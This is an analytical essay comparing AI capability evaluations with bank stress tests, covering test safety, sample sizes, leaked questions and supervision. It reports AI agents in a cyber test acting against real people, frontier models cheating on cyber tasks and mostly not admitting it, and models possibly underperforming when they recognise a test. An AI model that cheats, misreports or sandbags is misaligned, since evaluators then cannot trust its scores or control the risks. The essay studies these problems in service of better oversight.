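In August, AISI reported that AI agents it had given internet access for a cyber evaluation had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of the paused work around 1 October. A faulty stress-test model can make a bank's capital requirement too high or too low, but a faulty AI test can harm outsiders directly, so AI evaluators need safety reviews as well as accuracy checks.

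AI evaluators could copy the Federal Reserve's practice of having people who did not build a model examine it. A separate team could try to solve each new range by an unintended route before any AI model attempts it, then track whether the builders fixed the flaws it found. GAO's reviews of the Federal Reserve suggest adding an auditor from outside the institution, because managers can postpone fixing problems that internal validators raise. Outside review would be especially valuable at CAISSI if critics are right to worry about political pressure on its findings.

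A formula converts a bank's stress test result into a capital requirement. No evaluator has a comparable rule for AI models. AISI publishes its findings and works with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies, but these findings do not oblige a developer to do anything. The Commission can impose measures, but it has to decide in each case whether the developer has broken the law.

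An automatic rule would be hard to apply with only ten runs. Suppose the law restricted any model that completed The Last Ones at least three times out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would be restricted 62 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 20 percent, 32 percent of the time. The Federal Reserve's result can also be wrong, but the same data and models produce the same figure every time. More runs would help, and they are not expensive. At $168 each, 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000.

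The rule would also have to account for safeguards. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, which is a sensible way to measure what the model can do. But restricting a product based on that result alone would be like setting a bank's capital requirement from its loan losses and ignoring the income that absorbs them. Evaluators would need to rerun the test with the safeguards on to see how much of the ability remains. That result would be less certain, because someone may later find a way around the safeguards.

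The 2009 bank test suggests that an evaluator also needs a plan for handling bad results. Kathryn Judge, an expert Microsoft consulted, argues that the test was credible because Congress had already provided $700 billion, some of which could go to banks that failed it (Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*). Without such funding, supervisors are reluctant to reveal weaknesses because doing so could make a crisis worse. An AI evaluator that reported a dangerous ability could similarly alert attackers, so it would help to have measures ready to limit the damage, such as early warnings to companies whose systems are vulnerable.

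### Leaked questions and models that cheat

Bank supervisors worry that banks will exploit what they know about the supervisors' models. AI evaluators face a more basic problem, because an AI model that has seen the test questions during training may remember the answers. Suppose a model can answer half of a 600-question test, and 100 of the questions have leaked into its training data. If it gets all the leaked questions right, its score rises from 50 to 58 percent although its ability hasn't changed. Such leaks can happen by accident, whereas a bank has to rearrange its loans or hedges to benefit from a published formula.

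CAISSI keeps some of its tests secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISSI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale said that keeping the data private was essential because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they still answered most of the questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous.

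If the questions in a test like DualChem leaked, a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by training it to refuse those 600 questions without changing how it responds to similar ones. A bank could similarly choose loans whose losses the official model underestimates, but it would have to change its actual lending, while the developer could leave the rest of its model almost unchanged.

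An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can still allow public scrutiny by publishing what it tests, how it scores the answers, how many runs it makes and how often its own reviewers find mistakes. The questions have to stay secret for as long as the evaluator uses them, whereas the Federal Reserve can release a scenario once banks' balance sheets are fixed. Each use may also expose the questions to the developer, which may be able to see what its model receives. Evaluators therefore need a supply of new questions, which is expensive if they take as much effort to produce as Zero Energy.

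If a secret test decided whether a developer could sell a model in the US, the developer could complain much as the banks did about the Federal Reserve's unpublished models. This is a reason to use secret tests mainly to choose which models to investigate.

A model can also undermine a test while taking it, which a bank's loans cannot do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. If cheating means reaching the answer by a route the evaluator did not intend, a high score exaggerates the skill the test was supposed to measure, although finding the shortcut may itself take skill. An evaluator therefore has to read records of how the model reached its answers as well as count successes.

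The opposite error is harder to detect. A model that recognizes a test might behave more cautiously than it does in ordinary use, or fail at something it can do. The evaluator would then underestimate the model's risk, much as a supervisor does when a bank moves risky positions off its books for the measurement date. An AI evaluator could compare a model's behavior in tests with logs from ordinary use, but most evaluators lack the continuous access this requires.

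### Where the comparison fails

AI evaluators have no record of serious harm comparable to banks' record of defaults. The Federal Reserve can estimate how unemployment affects defaults because banks have recorded many of them, including those of 2007–09. Even so, it has had few chances to check its projections against a crisis. *The Fed's stress-test models are inaccurate*, an article by two banking industry advocates, points to one lucky case, in which the market shock in the 2020 test resembled what happened that March.

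To estimate expected damage from AI-assisted hacking the way the Federal Reserve estimates loan losses, an evaluator would multiply the number of attackers, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Tests like AISI's provide some evidence only about the chance of success, on a simplified network. If the number of attackers could be 100 or 10,000, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100 before accounting for uncertainty about the damage.

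A bank can lose money on credit cards, trading or fraud, and the same dollar of capital can absorb any of these losses. AI test results have no such common unit. An evaluator cannot add 22 steps of a network attack to a 50 percent score in chemistry, and stronger protection against hacking does not make up for weak protection against misuse in chemistry. The evaluator can only set a separate limit for each danger, and somebody has to decide how strict each one should be.

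**Subjects that change within months.** In the Federal Reserve's early tests, one year's projected losses were a good guide to the next year's because banks' loans change slowly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and another model then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If capabilities doubled every 4.7 months, they would grow almost sixfold between annual tests.

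A delay as long as the bank test's would also be a problem for AI evaluators. The data behind a bank's buffer date from 31 December and the buffer applies from 1 October, so the data have been at least nine months old when it takes effect. At the same rate, AI cyber capabilities would grow almost fourfold in nine months. An evaluator would therefore have to test each important new version of a model, and might need to test it again after release if developers or users found better ways to use it.

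### Bank supervision as a model for AI

*Stress Testing Governance* (2022), a law review article, describes stress tests as aimed at threats that, once they appear, leave too little time to prevent large-scale harm. An AI model that could break into many companies within days would fit that description. According to the article, agencies use such tests well beyond banking, though legal scholars have mostly studied the financial ones.

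*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for copying bank supervision more broadly, not just the annual test, because finance and AI are both complex and fast-moving, firms have strong reasons to game fixed rules, and accidents can do enormous damage. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest banking groups. The same staffing for the three to six US companies that the essay places at the AI frontier would take 45 to 120 people, more than the Commission's evaluation unit had in July 2026.

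The main weakness of the comparison, as the essay acknowledges, is that finance and nuclear power have accepted ways of measuring risk, while AI has no agreed measure of a model's safety. The essay concludes that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because officials can't write precise rules for something they can't yet measure. But supervisors with wide discretion can come to share the views of the firms they oversee, or hope to work for them later, and the essay says flexible supervision tends to make this problem worse.

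The Federal Reserve relied on judgment when it objected to banks' capital plans on qualitative grounds. An AI supervisor would need the same kind of judgment while its quantitative measures remain poor. It could expect the same complaints about vague criteria and confidential evidence, and would need to publish more of its reasons than the Federal Reserve did.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson. It warns that "no analogy perfectly fits" AI and finds genome editing and nanoscience instructive because their risks depend on how people use them. It groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity as fields where tests may provide insight about risk more than they trigger enforcement. Microsoft, as an AI developer, benefits from tests without automatic penalties. That description of bank stress testing does not fit the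 US test, which has set binding capital requirements since 2020, and is closer to what Christopher Appel of Better Markets wants the US test to become.

Microsoft's point about context is much stronger for some risks than for others. Whether a model gives dangerous medical advice depends on who uses it and whether a doctor checks the answer, so a single test before release can't show whether it is safe. The danger from a model that can take over a company's network depends much less on the customer, because anyone who gets past the safeguards can use that ability. One official test of every new model makes more sense for that ability, even though nobody can yet turn the result into something as simple as a capital ratio.
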